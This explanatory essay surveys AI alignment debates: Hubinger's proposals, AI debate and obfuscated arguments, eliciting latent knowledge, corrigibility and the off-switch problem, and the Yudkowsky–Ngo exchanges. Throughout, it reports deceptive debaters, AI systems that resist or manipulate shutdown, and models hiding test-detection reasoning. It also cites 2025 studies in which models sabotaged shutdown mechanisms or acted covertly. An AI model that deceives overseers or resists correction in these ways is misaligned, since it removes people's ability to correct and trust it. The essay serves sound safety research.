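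Training rewards the model that persuades the judge, so outer alignment requires honest and helpful advice to be the best way to persuade. Hubinger considered this very uncertain. Even a true argument may be hard to defend if it has many parts.

In his version, each debater can also inspect the other's internal workings and show the judge any sign of deception. But one of the two has to defend an answer it thinks is less likely, so a rule against all deception would forbid the debate itself. The debaters would also need practice at catching deceptive models, which somebody would have to build first.

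Programs had learned Go and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 by playing against themselves, which suggested that debate could be an efficient way to train models. But debates, unlike games of Go, need human judges, and people can judge only a limited number of them. Engineers could train a model to predict the judges' decisions, though debaters might learn to exploit its mistakes.

Debate had its best result on performance. Barnes and Christiano had proved that sufficiently strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a judge with limited time of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a very large class. Checking the answers to some of these problems directly could take exponentially many steps, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) for a problem of size 100. Hubinger pointed out that the proof needs arbitrarily strong debaters, which no real model will be.

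### Microscope AI

In microscope AI, engineers train a network to predict data and then use transparency tools to study what it has learned, instead of deploying it as an agent. For example, the tools might reveal that a network trained to predict illness from medical records uses a risk factor unknown to doctors. Doctors could then change their advice without letting the network treat patients.

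In theory, this proposal probably fails at outer alignment. Christiano had argued that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisers. Hubinger noted that this argument concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can match, so the practical danger was unclear. Engineers would try to avoid the inner alignment problem by stopping training as soon as their tools detected any optimisation. But a network that predicts a chess player's moves has to work out which moves are good, which is hard to distinguish from choosing moves.

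GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had shown that powerful predictors could be trained at a competitive cost, but nobody knew how much it would cost to extract what a predictor had learned. The largest doubt was whether better-informed people could replace AI agents. They might do so in managing a company, where a few important decisions matter most, but they could not replace agents that make huge numbers of small decisions, each worth too little to pay a person to make.

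### What the comparison found

Hubinger did not rank the proposals or conclude that any of them would work. He often found that a feature that made a system more useful also made it harder to trust. A model trained to win approval may produce ideas no person would have had, but also convincing nonsense, and its behaviour is harder to predict than that of a tree of people. STEM AI might cure major diseases, but it could not help to align other systems, because its safety comes from not modelling people, so it might even make the world more dangerous by speeding up technology.

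The proposals depended largely on transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a network. Five of the eleven relied on these tools directly, and the other six needed an overseer who would probably have to use them. The tools of the time were not good enough. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had given this as the main reason that methods for selecting systems by their internal workings were out of reach. Future tools would also have to work on a system that was trying to fool them.

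MIRI's Nate Soares made a similar criticism in July 2022. He endorsed work on transparency tools, but thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on an AGI's most difficult concepts, the AGI's design let people aim it at a goal they chose, and the tools gave them enough understanding to do so. He was sceptical of all three. He also discussed a plan he had heard from Hubinger, which was to find a training method that makes systems both capable and aligned and then publish it. Soares thought this only restated the problem and added requirements, though he said he might have misunderstood the plan.

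The most damaging criticism from Christiano's side came from the people developing debate. By the end of 2020, they no longer believed that their result about very strong debaters would apply to real ones.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Many of the debates were about physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning helped their case. Under the new rules for AI debaters, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it cannot adjust its answer.

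Another trick was to exaggerate confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the true outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the dishonest one −0.18, because being confidently wrong lowers the score sharply.

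The debate researchers could not fix a problem they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes, although nobody knows which. An honest debater can prove that such factors exist without finding them. A dishonest one picks a number *X* and claims that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which, because being able to tell for every *X* would let her factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that her proof contains a mistake he cannot locate.

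Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge might notice that the two arguments look very different. The physics debates worried them more. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater chooses a smaller claim that sounds reasonable, would support his answer, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He then defends that claim the same way, and so on. He ends up with a long argument in which almost every step is sound. If one step in a thousand is false and the judge checks ten at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the false step. An honest argument may be just as long, and a single mistake would ruin it too.

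As far as the researchers could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. Others had already seen that debate might fail when the best strategy is too hard to compute. The experiments suggested that dishonest debaters could cause this failure quite generally. But the evidence was informal, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

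The theorem about NEXP assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models would understand a subject well enough to guide the judge through a vast argument without writing all of it out, but they now called that hope overly optimistic. An expert can be rightly confident because of long experience and still be unable to prove her claim to a layperson step by step. They thought the judge could trust only arguments that were small enough to check or that would still hold despite several mistakes, and that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. They believed the problem might also limit amplification, which splits up questions similarly.

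Later theoretical work tried to remove the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why researchers did not have the models write out complete arguments. A complete argument that people can judge may be far longer than the computation that produced the AI's answer. If its length grows with the square of the number of steps in the computation, for example, a million steps become a trillion. The debaters therefore have to split the argument up, which lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute lists a paper on new rules that would prevent this.

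In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Suppose there are 100 parts, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, the honest opponent had to pick out the false part. The estimator can instead give each part a probability of 99%. The prover gains by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which it cannot do without knowing where the flaw is. If it hides the flaw again among 100 smaller parts, the estimator's error falls from 1 in 100 to at most 1 in 10,000.

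The paper gives a mathematical proof about these rules, not an experiment with trained models. One reader admired the proof but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are for schemes that split up questions. Another thought that the practical value of debate would depend on the cost of training models this way.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

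Debate was an attempt to make a model tell people everything it knows. Christiano approached the same problem more directly at ARC after he left OpenAI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a diamond in a vault with machinery too complicated for a person to operate. A network predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. A search program runs many sequences through the network, and the vault carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

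The video also looks good if the actions lead to someone swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train it to report such facts. They thought extra cameras were sensible but not enough, because a capable system might find a way to make their footage misleading too.

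The obvious first attempt is to give the network a second output, a "reporter", that answers questions. Engineers train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases people cannot judge. Training might produce a direct translator, which puts what the network has worked out into human terms. For example, if the network tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator checks those points for the diamond. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers in the simple cases, so training does not favor either one. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better in training because it repeats them.

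The same could happen with a language model. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers, includes an imaginary conversation with a model that says whatever people are likely to believe. The model assures its user that it is completely honest. When he asks for a superintelligent insight, it tells him that all problems are the fault of the people he already dislikes.

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training might fail. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do there, and the breaker looks for a dishonest reporter that would do just as well in training. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something else.

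The breaker's situation does not have to be likely, because the researchers wanted a strategy that would work even in the worst case. In the opening round, both the network and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of facts connected by probabilities. Real networks are messier, but the researchers saw no reason why a good strategy should fail in such a simple case. The method was a stricter version of the approach Christiano had described to Taylor, which alternated between proposals and reasons they must fail. It lets researchers reject an idea in an afternoon without building anything, but a counterexample does not show that the idea would fail in practice.

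The researchers hoped to make significant progress towards a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. They also invited proposals from the public. In ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the organisers wrote that they could describe a failure for every strategy they had thought of, though such failures might never come up in practice. The contest did not solve the problem. ARC's later research note, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, returns to the diamond and the cameras with a different approach, looking for predictions that the network produces in an unusual way.

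MIRI had worried about the same difficulty. In its 2016 machine-learning agenda, it called for a system that would gain nothing by tricking its own sensors. Soares wrote in 2022 that getting a highly capable AGI to answer its operators' questions truthfully would be an enormous advance.

Soares doubted that ARC's plan would achieve this. He was responding to a version he associated with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand the plan. Soares expected an AGI to gain many of its abilities suddenly, and perhaps not through gradient descent, just as people get most of their technical knowledge from culture, not genes. A reporter might understand the system well until then and suddenly lose track of its concepts. If the reporter became capable enough to keep up, people would need a way to keep it honest too.

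Christiano answered that he often thought about abilities that arise outside gradient descent, for example when an AI searches for hypotheses internally. He found the objection too vague to help him see why Soares thought the problem was so hard. He added that Soares could fairly say the same about ARC's hopes of solving it.

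## Whether willingness to be corrected is easy to train

The honest reporting that ARC wanted is one part of corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept and assist correction. If a system is corrigible, its operators can get its goals partly wrong and fix them later. Christiano thought training could produce this disposition fairly easily, while Yudkowsky expected that to be very hard.

### What corrigibility requires

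*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, it must repair it or at least tell them. It must preserve their ability to correct it as it changes, so any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

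Corrigibility requires more than obedience. If a company uses a program to pay its invoices and the log that records the payments stops working, an obedient program keeps paying, since nobody has ordered it to mention the log. A program that seeks its manager's approval may even hide the fault if the manager would be happier not knowing. A corrigible program reports it. A corrigible system does not have to share its operators' values, and corrigibility matters most when the system's values differ from theirs.

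In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano used the word more broadly. He wanted systems that help people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it does, clarify what they want, and keep control of their resources.

### MIRI's shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied a system with an off switch. The system acts once, the programmers press the switch or leave it alone, and the system acts again. It is an expected-utility maximiser, meaning it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The programmers also choose the utility of shutting down in response to the switch.

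Suppose the system's ordinary work is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the switch. The system can interfere to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

| Utility of shutting down | Do not interfere | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
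| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth 0 to the system, it does best by keeping the programmers away from the switch. If shutting down is worth 20, the system does best by getting them to press the switch, and it might do something harmful to alarm them into pressing it. The system has no reason to interfere only if the value is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shifts whenever the prospects of its work change.

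The researchers therefore tried a rule that keeps adjusting the shutdown utility to match what the system expects from carrying on. Under this rule the system won't sacrifice any of its work to influence the switch, but it also acts as though the switch will never be pressed. Suppose the system gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the switch on tails, it stays on only when the coin lands heads. The system considers only the cases where it stays on, so it expects 10 and builds the arm.

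The rule also compensates the system for anything it loses in a shutdown, so the system will not accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machines it builds respond to the switch. A system in charge of a construction site could end up with heavy machinery that keeps running after the programmers shut the system down.

Soares and colleagues did not think penalties for deception would work either, since a system with reason to deceive people would look for ways around them. They compared such penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. They left the problem open, and wrote that failing to produce corrigible systems seemed enough reason to abandon a project.

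### Christiano's crater

Christiano thought these difficulties depended on the kind of system MIRI had chosen. He had in mind a system that considers what its overseer wants in the short term. Before each action, it predicts how happy she would be if it took that action. She wants it to turn off when she presses the switch, so it turns off, and nobody has to balance its incentives.

A rough picture of people is enough to predict whether a plan would mislead them, as Dewey argued. Christiano thought that making this prediction was easier than devising a misleading plan. He expected these predictions to improve as systems became more capable.

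Christiano described the right behaviour as surrounded by "a massive crater" of good-enough behaviours. A system with good-enough behaviour still misunderstands some of what its operator wants. But it knows she wants it to understand her better, so it asks her what to do and does not deceive her, and her answers bring it closer to the right behaviour. It also tries to build successors that share her preferences, whereas most systems would pass on their own mistaken ones. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, instead of along a balance beam.

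The argument requires the system to care directly about the operator's wish to correct it. If it accepts correction only because this serves its own long-term values, and those are almost the same as hers, even a slight difference could make them adversaries. Christiano also granted that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible, and that corrigibility learned in training would need separate protection against rare failures.

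He thought training a system to be corrigible was much closer to breeding an animal for docility than to breeding it to care about some particular complicated thing. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans with basic methods. A later critic objected that breeders cannot test how a docile creature would behave with vastly more power, because the creature would not believe the test was real.

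### Yudkowsky's reply

In 2018 Alex Zhu published answers to common questions about Christiano's programme, and Christiano accepted them as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu described corrigibility as extreme caution about whether one is actually helping. He expected such caution to reinforce itself, because a cautious system would try to learn about more ways things can go wrong.

Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. But he doubted that gradient descent would find this core from human-labelled examples, because he considered deference "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". By this he meant that almost any detailed way of thinking and pursuing goals gives a system reasons to stop deferring.

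Yudkowsky compared a superintelligence that accepts correction to one that believes 51 is a prime number, although it is 3 × 17. The exception is easy to state, and he thought such a mind was possible. But much of what it learned about arithmetic would contradict this belief, so it would have to refuse to learn from the evidence or repair the fault. Engineers could train a system on people's guesses about what would follow if 51 were prime, but he thought this very unlikely to produce a belief that lasted as the system became more intelligent.

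Yudkowsky also expected training to leave what he called "weird squiggles" in a network. For example, an image classifier can label nearly every photograph correctly and still fail on one that looks ordinary to people. A system that searches hard for good plans produces unusual situations, so it is likely to run into some that it learned to handle wrongly. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these faults.

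Christiano answered that he needed a system that never fails in a way people cannot recover from, not one that matches their intentions exactly. He hoped it could avoid all such failures by a wide margin, and said engineers could retrain it on unusual situations as it created them. He agreed that retraining would not help if the system's one failure was to dismantle the means of correcting it. His best guess was that half of the disagreement was about amplification and half was about whether anything like gradient descent could provide worst-case guarantees.

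One commenter suspected that the broad basin contained systems that only seem corrigible. He imagined a system that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it is still in a test. Christiano replied that the basin he meant did not include such a system, and that overseers would need to look for it separately, using the methods for worst-case reliability he had listed in the exchange over amplification. He thought these methods could work but did not know whether any would.

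### An assistant that is 95% right

An assistant that runs a laboratory's purchasing might be right about its operator's wishes 95% of the time, getting 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. If Christiano is right, most of these mistakes are about details such as which supplier the operator prefers. The assistant still knows that she wants to hear about doubtful purchases, so it asks her and she corrects it. If this halves the errors each month, they fall to 25 per 1,000 decisions after one month and about 12 after two.

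The outcome is different if one of the errors concerns correction itself. If the assistant has concluded that she cares only about low costs and that her orders to stop a purchase are mistakes, it will work around those orders. Her attempts to correct this belief will fail because it treats them as mistakes too. It could still be right 95% of the time, so she can't tell from the overall score which kind of assistant she has.

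Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied a related failure in AI assistants that learn people's values and treat a shutdown order as evidence about those values. If the assistant thinks a purchase might be harmful, an order to stop is evidence that it is, so the assistant has reason to obey. Carey constructed cases in which the assistant loses this reason because programmers described the possible rewards incorrectly. For example, if they left out the possibility that the purchase is harmful, the assistant would learn nothing from the order. Christiano had warned about the same weakness, and in his own approach the assistant stops simply because the operator wants it to.

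Yudkowsky's point about unusual situations matters once the assistant compares many plans. If it has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each plan, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of misjudging at least one of 20. If it wrongly expects her to love a plan, it puts that plan at the top of the list. Christiano wanted a more capable overseer to find such mistakes during training, so his argument depends on whether the overseer can find the ones that matter.

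### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the problem MIRI left open. It notes that goals that look at most one step ahead are often corrigible but tend to perform worse, and it claims to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without this loss. The system acts on predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost. These predictions do not depend on whether it actually resists a change, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. If the method works, it answers MIRI's question about which goal to give a system. Yudkowsky's doubt about training would remain, because a network may not adopt the goal its designers write down.

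The researcher Max Harms wants to train systems with corrigibility as their only goal, because any other goal can give them a reason to resist shutdown. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, he said that his proposal had led to essentially no experiments. The available evidence therefore comes from models that also have other goals and tasks.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave thirteen models a simple task and told them that a shutdown would interrupt it. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when their instructions explicitly told them not to. The rates differed greatly between models and changed with the wording of the instructions. These results are evidence that ordinary training does not automatically produce corrigibility.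 But the researchers did not train the models to accept shutdown, so the experiment does not show how hard that would be.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried training OpenAI's o3 model against a related problem, covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They taught the model to reason about written principles against covert action before it acted. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

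This supports Christiano's view that training can teach the general idea and not just particular cases. However, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert action, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. The model also still acted covertly in 0.4% of cases, so the training did not make it fully dependable, and Christiano's standard was a system that never fails catastrophically.

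*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes the basin as an abstract picture of the ordinary engineering process, in which people test a design, find its faults and fix them. This process requires a system that does not interfere with it. Christiano expected engineers to be able to keep systems from interfering as they became more capable. Yudkowsky's objection concerns systems capable enough to hide their faults during tests. In the experiments on shutdown and covert action, researchers counted the misbehaviour they could detect, so the results refute neither view.

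## Whether capable problem-solving brings dangerous goals

Yudkowsky expected deference to be hard to train because of how he thought capable systems solve problems. He and Ngo discussed this in two long conversations in September 2021 and again in October. Ngo suspected that an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still have little tendency to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought that understanding and pursuing goals had so much in common that the first systems good at one would probably be good at the other.

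### Consequentialist cognition

Yudkowsky called the dangerous ability "consequentialism", meaning the ability to choose actions by searching for those that bring about some outcome, not the ethical theory. A system with this ability needs a range of possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to score the results. In MIRI's summary, such a process "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output".

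Yudkowsky gave his plainest example in a later conversation with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander thought GPT-2 had one goal, imitating text, which it pursued very consistently. Yudkowsky answered that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having a goal of blending apples. He then imagined a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the fridge and blended the apples it found there. If it did this in several houses with different kitchens, he would conclude that something in it was steering towards blended apples, because it kept reaching the same result from different starting points.

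Systems can be more or less consequentialist, meaning more or less able to find actions that lead to a particular outcome. A cat catches mice in many situations, probably without comparing imagined plans. Each success or failure adjusts its brain a little, and the adjustments add up to effective hunting behaviour. AlphaGo explicitly searches through possible moves, but only in Go. Yudkowsky thought GPT-2 was much less consequentialist than a person, though he added that nobody knew what was going on inside it.

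### Yudkowsky's argument

The steps below come from different points in the September conversations.

1. Somebody has to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have systems that could destroy the world if someone made them more powerful. One of the first developers would therefore have to perform a pivotal act.
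2. People cannot find a way to do this by themselves, or they could do it now. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to build microscopic self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He did not plan to do this and thought some other act would be easier to align. He used the example to show how powerful the act would have to be.
3. Finding such a plan takes a search over actions by their consequences. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated actions. A rulebook that covered every situation would be impossibly long, whereas a system that observes its situation and searches can work out what to do.
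4. Whatever the goal, this search favours plans that keep resources and avoid interference. Soares compared a good plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and around mirrors. It needs ways to correct its course, and people who try to shut the system down are one more thing that would throw it off course.
5. A system that only proposes plans is therefore dangerous too, since a plan has the same effects whoever carries it out. If an AI designs a microscopic machine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

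The fourth step depends on the idea that a system has to be coherent to be effective. Suppose a system trades five oranges for two apples and then trades the two apples for four oranges. It has lost an orange for nothing and will lose another each time it repeats the trades. Training that removes this kind of waste makes the system act more as if it had consistent preferences. Soares pointed out that the mathematics doesn't determine what those preferences will be, so a plan could be very effective at reaching a target nobody wanted.

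Yudkowsky thought a safe planner was possible. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. But he argued that developers would not get a safe planner by default. If engineers train a system to drive red cars, it will also be able to drive blue ones, because the skills are almost the same. The engineers might train it to refuse, but they could not expect it to lack the ability just because they had never shown it a blue car.

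The first two steps matter as much as the claims about cognition. If nobody needs to perform a pivotal act, or if a modest AI could help people perform one, developers may never need the kind of search that worried Yudkowsky. Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". He suggested that AI might help monitor other projects closely enough for the United States and China to cooperate, or produce evidence of danger that persuaded leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring was politically unrealistic and that AI would contribute little to it. He also thought that persuading leaders would require superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst ability to try to align.

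### Ngo's case

A document Ngo shared on 25 September started from the history of AI. People had once regarded chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost anything else. The systems that beat people at Go, StarCraft and Dota, and those that predicted protein shapes, were also far less general than people had expected. Ngo thought this pattern would continue until after AI had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

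Yudkowsky said he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ended, but he did not expect an AI that could design microscopic machines before then. The two therefore agreed that narrow systems could do impressive things, but disagreed about whether such systems could do anything powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Ngo also distinguished between reasoning about a goal and wanting it. A planner might read a description of an imaginary situation and write down how someone in it could reach a given goal. It must reason about consequences, but it does not choose its words to change the world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was possible in principle and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he thought training might not produce one, even if it used only imaginary situations, and a plan that would kill its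 operators in an imaginary situation might also kill them in a real one. If someone described the real world to the planner and connected its output to machines, it would become dangerous without any internal change.

According to Ngo, people seek power largely because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings, and groups often rewarded those who gained power. The human genome is also too small to carry what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world again, which makes people good at unfamiliar tasks. A network trained on mathematics has a different history. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky attributed its reasoning to a huge number of memorised shallow patterns and doubted that more layers of the same kind would lead to AGI. Ngo thought memorising patterns and understanding were on a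 continuum, because a system that memorises enough patterns has to find what they have in common. He admitted he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared.

What a system wants might also depend on its training. Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI:

- Predicting text, videos and other data.
- Reinforcement learning on bounded tasks, probably with human feedback.
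- Reinforcement learning on long-term goals in rich environments.

Most of his estimated probability of catastrophe came from training on long-term goals. He thought such training was a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments would be hard to make. Yudkowsky doubted that the need for environments would delay such training, since setting a hard problem usually takes less work than solving it. He agreed that bounded tasks could be safer, but thought the safety would come from the limits on the task and that human feedback would add little.

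Training could also leave out abilities that a system would need in order to take over. Ngo imagined an AI trained to run experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might interpret the results very well and still forget what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky included a similar limit in his list of precautions, but he did not trust it to hold. As he recalled, engineers had trained the network Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and found that it could handle about 4,000.

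Ngo thought obedience could be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips. If people rewarded an AI for obedience in many situations, he expected the resulting constraint to be about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he considered a constraint that strong a good starting point. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had selected people for spreading their genes, yet they ended up caring about other things. Ngo answered that our ancestors could not understand genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them aim at it directly. An AI that understood obedience would not have this problem, though it might still learn to seek approval instead.

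Ngo thought that even if very capable systems ended up with dangerous goals, AI could advance well beyond human ability before that happened. He argued that human goals and habits vary with culture and often depart from Yudkowsky's picture of a consequentialist, and that the first AIs above human level might depart from it too, in ways that people could influence through training. Yudkowsky thought these departures already shrank in people like Einstein, and that a pivotal act would need something well above human level. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designed microscopic machines and spent 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators would still be lethal.

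Ngo expected an AI trained only to answer questions to have trouble using its intelligence to influence the world. He compared it to chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but have trouble applying their intelligence to science because they did not evolve to do it. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate with Christiano, was not convinced. She thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than science and chimpanzee life do.

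### A factory through both views

Suppose a company asks an AI to plan a factory that will make ten million doses of a vaccine in its first year. There is a 20% chance that the owners will notice something they dislike and halt production, and an independent 10% chance that equipment trouble will make the factory miss its target. An honest plan then has a 72% chance of success (0.8 × 0.9). Adding progress reports that keep the owners from noticing anything raises the chance to 90%. A search that scores plans only by the number of doses will rank a plan with misleading reports above an honest one, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning the owners. It will favor plans that store spare pumps for the same reason. On Yudkowsky's view, having people carry out the plan doesn't remove the danger, because the misleading reports are part of the plan.

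In Ngo's view, the company could train a system only to choose tanks, pipes and production schedules in a simulation. The system might compare more designs than any engineer could, but it would have no reason to learn how to manage the owners. It could output a short description of the design and leave the details to the company's engineers, who would also write the reports. A reader of the first conversation similarly proposed that people give the AI little more than physics and chemistry and test its designs in simulations and isolated environments.

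A system like this might be enough for vaccines, but Yudkowsky would ask whether it was also enough for a factory that makes the machines in his pivotal act. He thought people might safely design those machines with a successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, if the two tasks were no different in kind. He doubted that they were the same kind of task, but said the answer could change his mind.

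### What inventing something new requires

In his conversation with Ngo on 4 October, Yudkowsky said that to invent such machines, an AI would need to discard assumptions that had worked before, find new ways to represent its questions, and decide which questions to ask. It would have to do this in areas where nobody could feasibly simulate a billion training examples. He asked why a system capable of all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or that it was itself part of the world. AlphaFold lacked the concepts needed to notice these things and had no way to invent them.

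Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to get more and more work out of narrow systems. They might, for example, train one system to provide missing simulations for another. Yudkowsky objected that if there was too little data to train the system that needed the simulations, there would also be too little to train the one providing them.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how scientific discovery works. Ngo thought it might depend on flashes of insight from a pattern-recognising process that has little to do with the insights' practical consequences. Yudkowsky compared this to seeing only the outside of a watch, where the hands seem to move independently although the same mechanism drives both. He argued that insights come to people who have been looking in promising places, and that they learned where to look from past successes and failures.

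Yudkowsky could not rule out that an AI might become a skilled scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him. In September he had said that one of the more plausible "miracles" was a narrow system that could design the machines without ever learning about people, though he did not think anyone should plan on it.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had less success in finding a test on which they would predict different results. Ngo proposed giving people of low measured intelligence an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky said the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 had not learned to produce its answers by reading textbooks. He said a fairer test would have people read about 1,000 arguments about inflation from Reddit and practise writing convincing ones of their own. He also thought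 that a later model might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by repeating arguments from the internet, and still be unable to do science. Ngo said this view was not unreasonable but made a suitable test harder to find.

### How goals arise in training

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed the question using the example of how children learn not to steal. When parents punish children for stealing, most eventually come to dislike stealing itself, while a few learn only to avoid getting caught. Alexander asked whether AI might learn the genuine aversion too.

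Yudkowsky expected that punishment would not give an AI a conscience as it can a child, because the process depends on something children inherit. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but only because they have the genes for it. In his view, a punished child likewise builds a conscience from parts that evolution supplied. He estimated that these parts take up very little space. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and if 90% of it does nothing and a tenth of the rest describes the brain's wiring, that description takes up 7.5 megabytes. Evolution had to build human feelings out of whatever simple parts were already there. Gradient descent directly adjusts a much larger network, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should arrive at the same feelings.

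Alexander offered a simpler explanation of how people learn not to steal. A five-year-old is so bad at stealing that he gets caught even when he thinks he won't. "Never steal" therefore works better for him than "don't steal if you'll get caught", and he may never revise the rule. Yudkowsky replied that people solve a certain logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching cheats than when it uses abstract symbols, which suggests an inherited ability to detect cheating. This is evidence that people are not blank slates, but it does not show that Alexander's explanation was wrong. Alexander later realised that he had been treating evolution and childhood as one process. In current AI, training has to serve as both.

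Yudkowsky was less pessimistic about training in a closed environment. Alexander asked whether an AI rewarded for finding diamonds or killing dragons in the video game *Minecraft* would pursue the next reward or develop drives of its own, such as a liking for food or good tools. Yudkowsky expected a narrow system built like AlphaGo to pursue the rewards quite faithfully. If some other tendency made it play worse, that would show up in training and gradient descent could remove it.

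He thought this might even work for a general system of human ability if the system worked in the same environment it had trained in, could do nothing during training that would harm its operators, had a reward that included everything people wanted, and could not become more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky knew of no task that met these conditions and could also protect the world from other AGIs. Ngo's bounded tasks come close to meeting them, so the disagreement again depends on how much people could accomplish with such tasks.

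### Where the two sides stopped

In his September document, Ngo wrote that he considered AI more dangerous than he had before the debate, mostly because the measures he had in mind would require more competent government than he could reasonably expect. He had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected, and he thought Yudkowsky put too much trust in one abstraction. In October, after thinking through the steps of inventing microscopic machines, he said Yudkowsky's position felt more compelling, but he was unsure how much of this came from a vague sense that intelligence is like magic.

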